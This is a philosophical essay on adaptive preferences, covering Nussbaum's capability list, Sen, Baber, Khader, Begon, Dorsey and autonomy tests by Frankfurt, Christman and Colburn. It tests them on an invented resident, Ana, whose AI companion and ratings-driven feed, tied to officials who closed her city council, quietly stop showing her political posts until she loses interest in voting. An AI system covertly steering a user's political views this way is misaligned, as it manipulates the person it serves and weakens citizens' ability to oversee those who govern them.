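In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum writes about women in India who accepted their situations in different ways. Vasanti, in Ahmedabad, had a husband who drank, gambled and beat her. For years she thought the beatings were painful and bad, but also something women had to put up with. She did not think she had rights that her husband was violating. She later left him and began to earn her own living with help from a women's organisation that lends money to poor workers.

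Jayamma carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala, where only men could move on to better-paid, skilled work. She knew this and did not protest, because she saw it as the way things were. In a dry region of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum met women who had been malnourished and without clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about this because they knew no other conditions. After a government programme encouraged them to discuss their situation, they began to demand water, electricity and visits from a health worker.

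Only the last group clearly lacked information. Vasanti knew all she needed to know about being beaten, and Jayamma could see what the men earned, so giving people more facts would not resolve every case. Vasanti's idea of what she was entitled to changed, and she gained a practical way to live without her husband.

Nussbaum concludes that we cannot measure justice by people's existing desires. If a government's duties depended on those desires, it would have owed the village women nothing until the discussions began, and would then have owed them water only because someone had made them discontented. A society would also owe people less if it had treated them worse and started earlier.

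Some philosophers and economists try to repair the desire-based view by counting only what people would want if they were well informed and free from intimidation. Nussbaum replies that a theorist who excludes desires produced by intimidation or a rigid hierarchy has already judged these to be bad conditions for forming desires, and that this judgement does not come from anyone's desires. She prefers to state openly what people are entitled to and to use desires as supporting evidence. For example, it matters to her that women who have learned to read rarely wish they had not. Elster's imagined journey back to the countryside relies on similar evidence.

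### The central capabilities

Nussbaum's list names ten capabilities that she thinks a decent society must secure for every citizen, up to a minimum level:

- life of a normal length
- bodily health, including food and shelter
- bodily integrity, including safety from assault and choice about having children
- the use of the senses, imagination and thought, with the education this needs
- emotional attachments
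- practical reason, which means forming and revising one's own plan of life
- affiliation with others, on terms that allow self-respect
- living with concern for animals and nature
- play
- control over one's environment, which includes political participation, property and work

Nussbaum also uses the list to identify adaptive preferences. The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns explains in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* that, for Nussbaum, people have adaptive preferences when they do not want something on the list because injustice, oppression, ignorance or unreflective habit has deformed their wants. Nussbaum does not object to adaptation in general. Breakey (2010), in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, cites her remark that people give up a childhood wish to fly and are better off for it. This does not meet her definition because flying, unlike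 clean water, is not on the list.

By this test, Lena's indifference to voting is a deformed adaptation if habit or the closure explains it, even though she never wanted a vote. This result depends on the list including political participation. Lena is well fed and has good medical care, so Sen's examples of hunger and illness do not cover her case on their own. Someone who values the vote only as a means to good services could accept everything Sen says about the Bengal widows and still see nothing wrong with Lena's life.

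Nussbaum wants governments to secure capabilities and leave people free to use them or not. Someone who fasts goes as hungry as someone who is starving, but could eat. Ana loses no capability in the variant of her case where she gives up meetings for music while the council is still open. She does lose one when the administration closes the council, whatever she thinks of the closure. Critics still object that a list of capabilities can be disrespectful to people who live well without something on it, including many disabled people.

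### Who should draw up the list

Sen and Nussbaum agree that satisfaction is a poor guide to deprivation, but Sen has declined to endorse a fixed list of capabilities. He often names important ones, such as nutrition, literacy and the ability to take part in community life, though he objects to theorists settling a single list for all purposes without public discussion. In *Making capability lists*, Claassen (2011) calls Sen's position democratic and Nussbaum's philosophical, and argues for Nussbaum's. Sen and Nussbaum also have different aims. Sen mainly wants to compare how well people are doing, and a comparison of famine relief schemes may need only a few capabilities. Nussbaum wants principles that could go into a constitution, and these have to be settled in advance.

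Robeyns describes an awkward consequence of Sen's position. If adaptation can lower what people want, it can also lower what they ask for in a public discussion. A group that has learned to expect little may leave a capability off its list because it seems unattainable. The village women in Andhra Pradesh might not have proposed clean water before the programme began. Sen can answer that people in a discussion, unlike people answering a survey, hear about other places and have to give reasons. The village women changed their minds by talking. But this answer works only where people can hear dissenting views and speak without fear, so a community needs some political freedom before it can use Sen's method.

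The administration in Ana's city has closed the place where residents could have debated the closure. If residents voted for the closure after three years of personalised feeds, that would not be the public reasoning Sen has in mind. Nussbaum's list avoids this difficulty because it does not depend on the residents' opinion, but residents may reasonably ask what authority a philosopher has over their constitution. Nussbaum answers that the list is open to revision, that she changed it after discussions in India, and that people with different religions and ways of life could accept it. Her answer brings back some of the public discussion Sen asked for.

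### Do people get used to deprivation?

Studies that follow the same people for years suggest that many deprived people are not content, though Sen and Nussbaum write as if they often are. In *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data*, Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi (2016) used data on almost 54,000 people living in Germany between 1985 and 2012. People were less satisfied with their lives when they were poor, especially when their poverty was deep, and there was little evidence that their satisfaction recovered as a spell of poverty went on.

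People adapt only partly to unemployment. In *Unemployment Alters the Set Point for Life Satisfaction* (2004), the psychologist Richard Lucas and colleagues followed more than 24,000 people in Germany over 15 years. Satisfaction fell sharply when people lost their jobs, then rose, but on average it did not return to its earlier level even after they found work. In a 2007 study of German and British panels, Lucas found that satisfaction also fell when people developed a long-term disability, and recovered little afterwards. These are averages, so many disabled people may still be highly satisfied.

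For *Making the Best of a Bad Situation* (2001), Robert Biswas-Diener and Ed Diener interviewed 83 people in Calcutta who lived in slums, worked in brothels or slept on the streets. On average, these people were slightly dissatisfied with their lives overall, and less satisfied than better-off comparison groups. But they were satisfied on average with particular parts of their lives. The researchers thought close family ties and friendships helped explain this, and good friendships can be a real source of satisfaction even for someone who sleeps on the street. The sample was small and each person was seen at only one point in time, so the study cannot show whether anyone had adapted.

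The development researcher David Clark, whom Robeyns quotes, concluded in 2009 that the evidence gives only limited support to claims of widespread adaptation. This weakens the practical side of Sen's argument. If poor people usually say their lives are going badly, a government that asks them will learn something important and has less excuse for overruling them. Sen's argument about what contentment can prove still holds, because even one starving person who is satisfied is enough to show that satisfaction and well-being can differ.

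Even partial adaptation can mislead a government that compares people by their satisfaction. Suppose poverty lowers a person's satisfaction score from 8 to 5, and the score recovers to 6 after ten years of poverty. A programme for the least satisfied would help the newly poor before people who have been poor for ten years, although both groups have the same income.

The German data also suit Elster's question better than Sen's. They cover people before and after they became poor, and people who have fallen into poverty remember a better life. The Bengal widows, the village women and Lena have known little else. To test Sen's claim about such people, researchers would have to compare their satisfaction with that of equally deprived people who grew up with more.

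People can also be dissatisfied with their lives and still have low aspirations. A woman may be unhappy about being poor, for example, yet never consider university. Tania Burchardt, whose work Robeyns summarises, found in a study of British people born in 1970 that aspirations varied with social background. Among sixteen-year-olds who could have stayed in full-time education, those with a history of deprivation made markedly different choices from their peers. Adaptation is one explanation, but some of these teenagers may have wanted to stay in education but needed the wages more.

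Breakey suggests that failures to adapt could help researchers separate basic needs from other wants. For example, people who find that nothing they do improves their situation often become passive without becoming content, a condition psychologists call learned helplessness. He takes this as a hint that people need some control over their lives. On this view, the German findings count in favour of a list like Nussbaum's, since they suggest that poverty deprives people of something they cannot simply stop needing.

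The reverse inference is weaker. A person can adapt completely to the loss of something important if its absence causes no daily discomfort. Hunger and unpaid bills remind people of what they lack, but a closed council may not affect Ana's or Lena's ordinary day. So evidence that people seldom get used to poverty gives little reason to expect them to go on wanting a vote they had lost.

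## When accepting limits is reasonable

Many children want to become the best opera singer or basketball player in the world, and nearly all lose the wish as they grow up. In *What are Adaptive Preferences?*, Jessica Begon (2015) takes these examples from Nussbaum and points out that we do not distrust an adult's more modest career plans, even if the change happened unconsciously.

If most adaptation is harmless, we need a way to identify the harmful kind. One approach is to look at what people have come to accept. Someone who gives up on opera still has plenty of good lives to choose from, while someone who accepts hunger or beatings may not. Nussbaum's list of capabilities provides a test of this kind. Other philosophers have tried to improve on it or argued that we can do without it.

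### Reasons to want less

The Stoics and Epicureans advised people to give up desires they were unlikely to satisfy, which Breakey calls Hellenistic adaptation. A hopeless desire brings anxiety and then disappointment, and pursuing it takes effort away from things the person could have. Elster approved of such changes when people make them deliberately. Breakey replies that many cases fall between a Stoic's training and the fox's self-deception. For example, someone who burns an old lover's photographs is changing his own wants and knows roughly what he is doing.

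Breakey distinguishes this from resignation, in which people still want something but have come to believe that their wants don't matter. He thinks Vasanti was resigned, because she put up with the beatings but never came to prefer them.

In 2009, the philosopher Donald Bruckner offered a broader defence of adaptive preferences, arguing that what people want normally gives them some reason to act, even if they want it only because other things were out of reach. His test is whether the person would stand by the preference after examining it. Breakey illustrates the idea with Amy, whose parents hoped to make a fortune from her talent for tennis and forced her to practise relentlessly as a child. Amy is now free of them and still loves the game. Stopping her from playing would harm her, however badly her parents behaved.

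Bruckner's test depends on the quality of the reflection it relies on. He accepts that some reflection is too poor to count, since people can think over an inconsistent set of preferences and still stand by it. He also thinks that requiring full information about every alternative would be too demanding. The wife in Friedman's example, who wants to have only obedient desires, could meet many of the standards in between, because she would judge her obedience by the values that made her obedient. Amy's case is more convincing, partly because she can put down her racket whenever she likes.

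Ana might pass the test the same way the wife does. Ana's lack of interest in politics would then be rational in Bruckner's sense, but that would not give the administration a reason to keep the council closed.

### Choosing the least bad option

Many of the women in this literature may never have adapted their preferences. *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (Baber, 2017) distinguishes desires, which people feel as cravings or frustrations, from preferences, which are dispositions to choose one thing over another after due thought and with all the relevant information. People can lose a desire but keep the preference. For example, Baber is on a diet and no longer craves bread and cheese, but would go back to them at once if they stopped causing weight gain.

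Jayamma, the woman who carried bricks at a kiln, is one of Baber's main examples. Baber thinks she ranks her options in this order:

1. a better job, with no feelings of outrage or frustration
2. her present job, with no such feelings
3. her present job, with those feelings

A woman with no offer of a better job settles for her second choice and does not waste energy on anger. Vasanti's husband sometimes beat her. She wanted a home without beatings, but she stayed because she thought her only alternative was living on the street, which she considered worse. When she left, her own family took her in, contrary to custom.

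If Baber is right, a utilitarian can say, without using a list of capabilities, that both women were badly off. They were far down their own rankings and needed better options. *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* makes a similar argument about a mother who marries off her ten-year-old daughter. The mother knows that child marriage is harmful and doesn't think it good, but she cannot feed the girl and a man with a steady income can. Because she chose out of poverty, her choice is very weak evidence of what she values.

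The main problem with Baber's account is that its definition of a preference leaves very little room for preferences to adapt. In surveys, many women say that a husband can be justified in beating his wife, but opinion sometimes changes quickly. In Nigeria the share fell from 44 per cent in 2003 to 21 per cent in 2013. Baber suggests that many of these women were reporting the local rules, and that education taught them that other rules were possible. That may be true, but Baber counts knowledge of other moral codes as relevant information. A woman whose values changed when she learned of other codes would therefore also count as having had her later preference all along.

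Baber accepts one real case of adaptive preference. In 1973, bank robbers in Stockholm held several employees hostage in a vault. One hostage, Kristin Ehnmark, begged the prime minister by telephone to let her leave with the robbers, and she later said that a person's values change in such a situation. The hostages were not eager to escape when they had the chance. By contrast, Vasanti and the village women in Andhra Pradesh took better options once they believed they were within reach, so Baber concludes that their preferences had not changed.

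We can apply this test only to people who have had a better offer, and Jayamma never got one. Baber objects that Nussbaum was speculating about how Jayamma saw her rights. Baber's own claim that Jayamma would eagerly take a better job is also a guess, though a more likely one.

Nussbaum gives another answer in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options* that does not depend on what the women preferred. She argues that there is something wrong with not seeing oneself as a bearer of rights and an equal citizen. Vasanti could have wanted the beatings to stop as much as anyone and still not have seen herself that way.

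Ana resembles the hostages more than she resembles Jayamma, because she says sincerely that she would keep the council closed. If she would still choose an open council but saw no prospect of one, Baber's account would fit her well, and we could infer little from her silence.

### Disability and the charge of adaptation

A test by content can also wrongly class lives that are going well as bad. Many disabled people say they value their lives as they are, and sceptics often put this down to adaptation. In *The Minority Body* (2016), the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes defends the testimony of physically disabled people. According to a review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, she takes the sceptics to mean that people had limited options and came to prefer something worse than the alternative.

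Barnes replies that limited options are little reason to doubt someone's contentment, because everyone's body limits what they can do. Men cannot give birth, and a gay man cannot have a biological child with his partner, but we do not distrust them when they say they are content. The sceptics therefore have to rely on the claim that disability makes a life worse. Many disabled people deny this, so the sceptics need independent evidence for it before they can use it to dismiss what those people say.

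Some of the testimony also describes what people do, not just how satisfied they feel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026) quotes Connie Panzarino, who was mostly paralysed and could swallow only puréed food. She ran a psychotherapy practice, owned her home, travelled, made art by mouth and took her blender out to dinner with friends. A sceptic who discounts her happiness still has to explain what her life lacked.

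Barnes also has to explain why we may distrust a kidnap victim who praises the kidnapper. She answers that an injustice by other people produced the victim's preference, whereas a disability, like sex or sexuality, is a fact about the person. Begon thinks this is the wrong distinction. Chronic pain is as much a fact about a person as deafness is, but it can take away capabilities that are central to a decent life, and no social reform would fully restore them. Deafness need not take away such capabilities, and when deaf people lose education or work, it is usually because other people have organised schools and workplaces for those who can hear.

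Avram Hiller's 2023 review of research on disability and well-being, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, found strong support for the claim that most disabled people lead good lives. It also found that they tend to rate their well-being somewhat lower than other people do, and that prejudice and exclusion may not explain the whole gap. These averages don't settle the dispute, because they can't show that any particular contented person is mistaken.

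Nussbaum has changed her list of capabilities to allow for lives without sight or hearing. An early version included the use of all five senses, which implied that no blind or deaf person could flourish, while later versions mention only the use of the senses. People who live well without something on a list are best placed to show that the list is mistaken. They could never correct the list if we treated their contentment as a distorted adaptation just because they lacked something on it.

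### Khader's definition

In 2011, the philosopher Serene Khader, writing about development work, proposed a narrower definition, in which a preference is inappropriately adaptive if it meets three conditions.

- It is inconsistent with basic flourishing. The word "basic" keeps the standard low, so a taste for a quiet life does not qualify, but a willingness to go hungry so that one's husband can eat more may do.
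- The person formed it under conditions that do not favour flourishing. This excludes a well-off person who had other options and freely joined a religious order that lives in poverty.
- It would change under better conditions. Khader asks only for a reasonable belief that the person might change her mind after discussion and with better options, but this is still a prediction, which someone could check.

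The definition may be too broad. A political prisoner on hunger strike prefers to go without food, formed that preference in prison, and would drop it if the authorities met her demands. She seems to meet all three conditions, even though she is resisting her situation rather than adapting to it.

The example also shows why we cannot infer from Khader's conditions that a person is failing to think for herself. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* explains that Khader denies that these preferences amount to a lack of autonomy. Some theories define autonomy by how people form their preferences, and she finds each of these implausible, unsuitable for development work or morally objectionable. Other theories define it partly by what people prefer, and she argues that these would recommend objectionable ways of changing people's minds. Khader thinks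 an aid worker should discuss with a woman what stands in the way of a life the woman would consider good.

### Criticising the options without dismissing the person

Khader points out that the Bengal widows may have been responding rationally to a situation that was unlikely to change. Begon adds that a widow who gives her food to her children may expect them to look after her later, so going hungry may serve her interests as well as any option she has. That does not weaken her claim to food or medical care.

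Begon therefore distinguishes preferences that are a poor guide to a person's own interests from preferences that are a poor guide to what people are owed, though a preference can be both or neither.

| | Good guide to the person's interests | Poor guide to the person's interests |
|---|---|---|
| Not misleading about what people are owed | A captive who wants to be free | The fox, which has no right to the grapes |
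| Misleading about what people are owed | A widow who goes hungry for her children | A hostage who does not want to be freed |

A critic can say that the widow deserves more food without calling her irrational. Similarly, if nothing Ana does will reopen the council, losing interest in it may be the most sensible thing she can do, and a critic can accept this while still objecting to the closure.

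Begon (2020), in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, holds that all adaptive preferences lack autonomy, though only those that are a poor guide to the person's interests are irrational. Khader denies that they all lack autonomy, which seems more plausible for a widow who has weighed her children's needs against her own. Poverty has left her with bad options, but it has not necessarily impaired her judgement in choosing between them.

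### Is adaptation itself the fault?

The philosopher Dale Dorsey argued in 2017 that if the usual examples of adaptive preferences are troubling, it cannot be because the preferences are adaptive. He takes no position on whether the examples are troubling.

Two invented cases show why someone might think so. In both, a woman prefers to stay with her violent husband. The first woman came to prefer it because she had nowhere else to go. The second has a safe home available but stays because she has always believed that a good wife should. If the first woman's preference is a poor guide to her well-being, so is the second's, but only the first woman's is adaptive. The adult who gave up on opera also has an adaptive preference, and it troubles nobody. So a preference doesn't have to be adaptive to be bad for someone, and some adaptive preferences do no harm.

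This argument is strong as a claim about well-being, but it less clearly works for justification. Suppose Ana's neighbour Marta watched the council for ten years while it was open and decided appointed officials would do better. After the closure, she and Ana give the same answers to the survey. Marta's opinion is some evidence against the council, but Ana's is weaker evidence because she might have lost interest after the closure no matter how good the council had been.

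Dorsey could reply that Ana's opinion is faulty because it depends too little on the council's merits. A family tradition of despising politicians could produce the same fault without closing any option. This reply seems right, so adaptation does not explain what is wrong with her opinion. But if we learn that someone came to dislike an option after losing it, we still have a reason to check whether they are judging the option or only getting used to its absence.

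### A comfortable life without a vote

A test based only on the content of Ana's survey answers must treat the original case and the variant alike, but it can distinguish two of her preferences within the variant. Begon contrasts a celibate monk, who sees the value of the opportunity he gives up, with someone who thinks the opportunity does not matter. Ana was like the monk when she chose music over meetings, but when she later came to think that the council should stay closed, she rejected the opportunity itself.

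If political participation is on the list, Ana accepts less than the minimum in both cases, and that opinion fails the test. If it is not, and her health, income and friendships are secure, the opinion passes in both cases. Khader's definition would not cover her then either, because it requires all three conditions to be met, and a preference consistent with basic flourishing fails the first.

One argument for including political participation concerns security. Ana's stipend, medical care and AI companion all depend on officials she cannot remove. Breakey quotes the Stoic Epictetus, who held that whoever can give or take away what we want is our master. Breakey uses this as a reason to want less. But the only thing Ana has stopped wanting is the vote, which gave her some control over those officials. She still wants everything they can take away, so by Epictetus's standard she has become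 less free.

Another argument concerns her standing. Even if the officials never fail her, they make decisions for her without giving her a part in them, as parents do for a small child. Someone who shares Nussbaum's view of equal citizenship will think an adult is owed more than good care.

Many lives seem to go well without political participation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Jerome Segal's point that a life can go very well without one or more of the capabilities that Nussbaum regards as essential. Many people who live abroad cannot vote in national elections there, sometimes for decades, and it would be strange to say that all their lives fall below a decent minimum. Someone could object that they often have a vote in another country and benefit from laws that local voters can defend, but anyone who says this accepts that a person can live well where only other people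 vote.

Political participation is also a vague requirement. It could mean electing a council, signing a petition or rating officials in an app, so Ana's administration could set up a suggestion box and declare that it had met the requirement. Baber makes a similar complaint about another item on Nussbaum's list, a life of normal length, because the list doesn't say how long that is or who should come first when resources are scarce.

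Begon makes the list depend on what people can reasonably expect at a given time. People in the sixteenth century could not expect modern medicine, so it was not part of their minimum. This is sensible for medicine but risky for the vote, because if enough people stopped expecting a say in government, a list based on their expectations might leave it out. A defender of the list would have to insist that reasonable expectations depend on what is feasible, not on what people have grown used to.

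Part of the disagreement comes from using the same minimum to judge whether a life is good and to decide what governments owe their citizens. Ana's life can be good even if her government denies her something it owes her. Segal's point counts against the claim that a good life requires the vote, but not against the claim that governments owe citizens the vote. Rejecting the second claim would require showing that citizens have no right to a say in how they are governed, and Ana's comfort doesn't show that.

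Begon also proposes a way for contented people to challenge the list. They do not have to value a capability, but their rejection of it counts as reliable only if they have had the chance to use it. This would exclude Lena, who has never had a vote. Ana voted for years, so she knows what she is rejecting, but she came to reject voting only after she had lost the vote. Begon sometimes asks whether people have experienced the opportunity, which Ana has, and sometimes whether they had it when they formed the preference, which Ana did not.

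Even if we accept Ana's preference as her own, it settles only some questions. Breakey argues that an adapted preference can support a person's consent to what happens to her, but not a decision about which opportunities other people should have. A woman living under illiberal laws may reasonably decide that she does not want a career, but she is mistaken if she concludes that careers are wrong for her daughters, who may live under different laws. Ana may likewise give up her own vote, but when she says that the council should stay closed, she is also giving up Lena's vote.

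## Testing how a preference was formed

We can't tell Ana's two cases apart by the content of her answers, so it may help to look at how a want arose or how the person regards it, as several philosophers do. Most of them were writing about autonomy in general rather than adaptation. Their tests are neutral about content, so any want can pass, even a wish to obey, if it has the right origin or the right place in the person's thinking. We can therefore apply these tests without first deciding whether voting belongs on a list of capabilities.

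### Wanting to have the want

A smoker who craves a cigarette may also wish the craving would go away. In 1971 the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt based an account of free will on wishes of this kind. He used the term "second-order volition" for a wish that a particular desire be the one that moves you to act. In a passage quoted in course notes from Pomona College, Frankfurt says that freedom of the will lies in "securing the conformity" of one's will to one's second-order volitions. An addict who takes a drug while wishing that the craving did not move him lacks this freedom. So does a "wanton", Frankfurt's term for someone who has no second-order volitions.

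Frankfurt wrote about free will, but later writers adopted his account as a model of autonomy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin applied a similar idea directly to autonomy. At first he held that autonomous people must identify with their desires. By 1988 he had dropped that requirement and defined autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's first-order preferences, and to accept them or try to change them in light of higher-order preferences and values.

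After three years under the administration, Ana would probably say that she is glad not to care about politics. She would say the same in the variant, where she gave up meetings for music while the council was still open, so she passes Frankfurt's test in both cases. But in her first year under the administration, she might have noticed her interest fading and wished she cared more, which would have made her rather like the unwilling addict. By the third year that wish has faded too. Frankfurt's test would then count her as freer than before, even though the same influence has only gone further.

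Marilyn Friedman used the example of an obedient wife, who wants to have only obedient desires, as a counterexample to Dworkin. Other philosophers later used it against Elster. On Dworkin's account, the wife governs herself when she suppresses her dislike of washing the dishes. Colburn reports that Friedman thinks the wife may be more autonomous if she acts on that dislike and tries to change her wish to be obedient, which came from her upbringing. Colburn asks why higher-order wishes should have any special authority.

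A defender could require the wife to endorse her higher-order wish as well, but that endorsement would need endorsing in turn. Frankfurt tried to stop the regress with wholehearted identification, a commitment so decisive that no further question arises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* describes the usual objection that a hypnotist could implant the whole hierarchy of desires at once, including the wholehearted commitment. It also discusses Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife, who moves house for her husband's career, buys the clothes he prefers and counts her own interests as less important than his. She shows no ambivalence, so she meets Frankfurt's condition.

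Friedman proposed that no level should have final authority, and that people are autonomous when their wants, standards and highest principles have become integrated. John Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) objects that severe conditioning can produce a perfectly integrated set of desires, or even a whole life that is coherent on the conditioner's terms. Friedman does not conclude that an oppressive upbringing always destroys autonomy. In later work she allows that a woman who stays with an abusive husband because of religious norms she cares about can be autonomous, though less so than a woman who rejects norms that devalue autonomy.

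Dworkin saw that endorsement needed protection from bad influences. He added a requirement of procedural independence, which separates influences that subvert people's critical faculties, such as hypnotic suggestion, from those that improve them. He admitted he had no general account of the difference, but Christman and Colburn each offer one.

### Accepting how the want arose

In *Liberalism and Individual Positive Freedom*, Christman (1991) describes a woman whose culture has taught her that women should be humble companions to their husbands, however badly the husbands treat them. She moves to a society where women have many opportunities, and her abusive husband tells her she may leave whenever she likes. Only her own desire to stay keeps her there. Christman considers her unfree because her upbringing never let her weigh her emerging values against reasonable alternatives.

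He holds that a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if four conditions are met:

1. She was in a position to reflect on the processes that led to the desire.
2. She did not resist its development when she attended to those processes, or would not have resisted if she had attended to them.
3. Her lack of resistance did not come about under the influence of factors that inhibit self-reflection, unless she autonomously chose to expose herself to them, in which case such factors had to be absent from that choice.
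4. The judgements involved in her reflection, and the desires that result, are minimally rational for her.

Christman's third condition excludes factors such as drugs and emotional stress. Requiring only their absence avoids Frankfurt's regress, because nobody has to endorse the reflection itself. The fourth condition mainly excludes glaring inconsistencies. In *History and Personal Autonomy*, Mele (1993) criticised a companion version that required rationality only of the reflection on how the desire developed. Someone could have acquired a desire sensibly and be quite irrational about it now. Christman told Mele that he wanted to require present rationality too.

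The reflection can be hypothetical, and it concerns how a desire formed rather than the desire itself. Christman gives the example of falling in love. People often would not have chosen beforehand to love a particular person, but their autonomy depends on their attitude to how they came to be in love. His conditions do exclude some ordinary desires. When he is tired and would rather keep working, he counts his desire to sleep as not autonomous, because understanding its causes does not enable him to resist it.

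The verdict of Christman's test on Ana depends on when she reflects. Before the closure, someone could have told her that her companion and feed would mention the council less and less if the subject lowered her ratings. Ana valued her vote then, so she would probably have objected to losing interest that way, and might have switched the feed off. If so, her present opinion is a deformed adaptation under the test. Looking back today, she might not mind the same process, since the feed also stopped showing her football and she has never missed it.

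The second condition concerns resistance while the desire was developing, so its wording favours asking the earlier Ana. But when Christman discusses upbringing, he has adults look back and judge the practices that formed them. Looking back is the only option for Ana's daughter Lena, who had no settled views before the influence began. Christman's model also assumes a childhood free of manipulation, which he admits is highly artificial.

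The variant is easier, at least in part. Ana knew that she was giving up meetings for music, and she had no reason to resist the way her love of music grew. But she formed her later opinion that the council should stay closed under the same feed as in the original case, so it needs the same scrutiny.

### When the influence also shapes the reflection

The philosopher Paul Benson objected in 1991 that some people would not resist the process that formed their preferences even if they understood it. His example is a successful eighteen-year-old student who feels bad about herself because she does not have "the right look", and spends a lot of time and money on her appearance. She has absorbed the fashion industry's standards so deeply that she would probably have accepted their influence if someone had pointed it out.

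Christman raised a similar objection to an earlier test by Robert Young, who counted a desire as autonomous if people still identified with it after learning where it came from. Christman replied that severe enough conditioning would also control what they identified with afterwards. His third condition is meant to handle such cases, but drugs and stress are poor models for them, because the student's mind is clear. She passes if "factors that inhibit self-reflection" covers only what clouds the mind. If the phrase also covers anything that keeps good objections from occurring to her, we need to know which influences do that, and Dworkin could not answer that question.

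Ana's mind is clear too. But when she thinks about the council, she may remember the long meetings and forget the bus route it saved, because nothing has reminded her of the route for three years. More reflection of the same kind would not remind her of it. Her own letters from before the closure might help. Her judgement then also had causes she didn't choose, but the companion and the feed could not yet affect it.

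Christman has since revised his test to ask whether people who reflected on how a desire developed would feel alienated from it, either by judging it negatively or by reacting to it with negative emotion. The revised test takes account of the unwilling addict's distress, but it makes the problem of contented people worse, because the more thoroughly Ana has adapted, the less likely she is to react badly.

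Christman denies that personal self-government requires taking part in politics. The traditional argument for this requirement is that government institutions shape people's values, so people with no say in those institutions do not govern themselves. He replies that governments in large modern societies do not dictate a good many of their citizens' concerns. That reply is weaker in Ana's city, where the companion she confides in depends on the officials who closed the council.

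### Colburn's two conditions

Colburn defines autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living in accordance with that decision. People decide for themselves to the extent that they meet two conditions:

- Endorsement: if they reflected on what to pursue in life, they would judge some things to be valuable.
- Independence: their reflection is, or would be, free from factors that limit how far they are deciding for themselves.

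Endorsing a choice requires only a disposition to explain it if asked. Colburn imagines a talented pianist and geneticist who devotes herself to curing cancer without ever consciously weighing medicine against music. She still endorses her choice, because she knew the alternatives and could have explained why she chose as she did.

A commitment is not independent if it results from covert influence. An influence is covert if it explains a person's commitment but could not explain it if the person knew about it. *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective* (Colburn 2015) gives a more precise definition. A preference is covertly influenced when some set of facts, together with general laws such as those of psychology, makes it inevitable that the person has the preference, she does not believe all of those facts, and they could not explain the preference if she did. Colburn uses this definition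 to identify the preferences whose satisfaction makes a person's life go better, so it applies to well-being as well as autonomy.

The fox fits the definition. It thinks its reason for not wanting the grapes is that they are sour, but it believes they are sour only because it cannot reach them. If it understood this, it could no longer cite their sourness as its reason.

Colburn's other main example, which he takes from the philosopher Roger Crisp, is a cinema that flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film. The frames pass too quickly for anyone to notice, and in the interval people want ice cream. The market researcher behind the supposed experiment later admitted that it was fake, but the story works as a thought experiment. The customers believe that they want ice cream because it is nice. If they found out about the frames, Colburn says, the desire might disappear,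 or it might persist as a craving they would rather not have. They might also find that they had good independent reasons to want ice cream, in which case the frames were not the real explanation.

Crisp thinks ordinary advertising often works in a similar way. A cosmetics company may link its product to customers' unconscious desire for adventure. If it asked them openly whether they had a sense of adventure and told them to buy the product for that reason, the link would look ridiculous and stop working.

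Character planners know that they are changing their wants to fit their limits, and why, so character planning is not covert. Colburn allows that they may still use covert means. For example, someone who has failed to change by willpower might openly decide to have an expert in covert persuasion change him. A man who asks his AI companion to wean him off gambling and lets it choose the method is planning his character in this sense, but Ana made no such request.

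Colburn's claim that adaptation is always covert is true only if adaptation is unconscious by definition. Adults who gave up on becoming opera singers often know why, and knowing does not revive the ambition. Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, reports a referee's observation that adaptive preferences, in the broad sense that includes conscious adaptation, need not involve covert influence. Colburn's test is more plausible as a way of sorting adaptive preferences than as an objection to all of them.

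### A feed disclosed only in general

Ana has always known that her feed adjusts to her ratings, because the administration told everyone so, but she does not know how the adjustments affected her view of the council. Suppose she gave low ratings to a few posts about the council in the first spring, the feed then showed her fewer, and within a year it showed her none. Unlike the cinema audience, she could see everything the feed showed her, but she could not see which posts it had left out.

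Colburn does not discuss AI, but one of his footnotes is relevant to Ana's case. He asks whether a preference could survive knowledge of the particular facts that explain it, rather than knowledge of the general laws involved. He thinks it would be implausible to call a preference inauthentic merely because learning a general law would put the person off it. Ana's general knowledge about feeds therefore does not show that the influence on her was open, because she can know that feeds shape people's interests without knowing the facts that explain her own loss of interest. So an administration does not answer the charge of covert influence by pointing to its published description of the feed.

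Her ignorance of those facts does not prove the charge either. Colburn imagines waking up with a wish to climb Ben Nevis and being unable to work out why. He may have seen a photograph of the mountain a few days earlier. Learning this would not spoil the wish, so nothing is wrong with it. An influence recorded on a server, in a file Ana will never read, could be just as innocent. Whether it was covert depends on whether she would keep her opinion after reading the record.

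| After learning the cause | Ice cream | Ana's opinion of the council | Was the influence covert? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The preference lapses | The customer no longer wants any | She wants the council back | Yes |
| It persists, but she rejects it | The customer has an unwanted craving | She still cannot care about the council, but wishes she could | Yes |
| It persists for other reasons | The customer has always loved ice cream | She points to three years of good services | No, if those reasons explain it |
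| It persists, and she accepts the cause | The customer does not mind that the frames did it | She does not mind that the feed did it | No |

Colburn mentions the last possibility only in a footnote, where he says it might be true of unusual people in the cinema. It is probably common with feeds. Someone who discovers that a feed led her to Portuguese cooking will usually be grateful. Colburn similarly sees nothing wrong with a love of Handel that began when a friend lent him a CD. The same feed can therefore be an open influence on one of Ana's wants and a covert influence on another.

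In the original case, Colburn's test is inconclusive until we know which row of the table describes her. In the variant, her preference for music over meetings passes easily because she already knows how it arose, but the test is still inconclusive about her opinion that the council should stay closed.

Bruckner makes two criticisms that complicate the test. He thinks Colburn may be confusing the cause of a preference with the reasons that justify it. A customer can accept that hidden frames made her want ice cream and still cite its taste as a good reason to eat it. Bruckner also says Colburn overlooks the difference between what first produced a preference and what sustains it now. If Ana had watched the posts about the council disappear month by month, she might have gone looking for them and never lost interest. But habit might be enough to sustain her opinion if she only learned after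 three years that they were gone. Bruckner would ask whether she stands by the preference after reflecting on its content and how it was formed.

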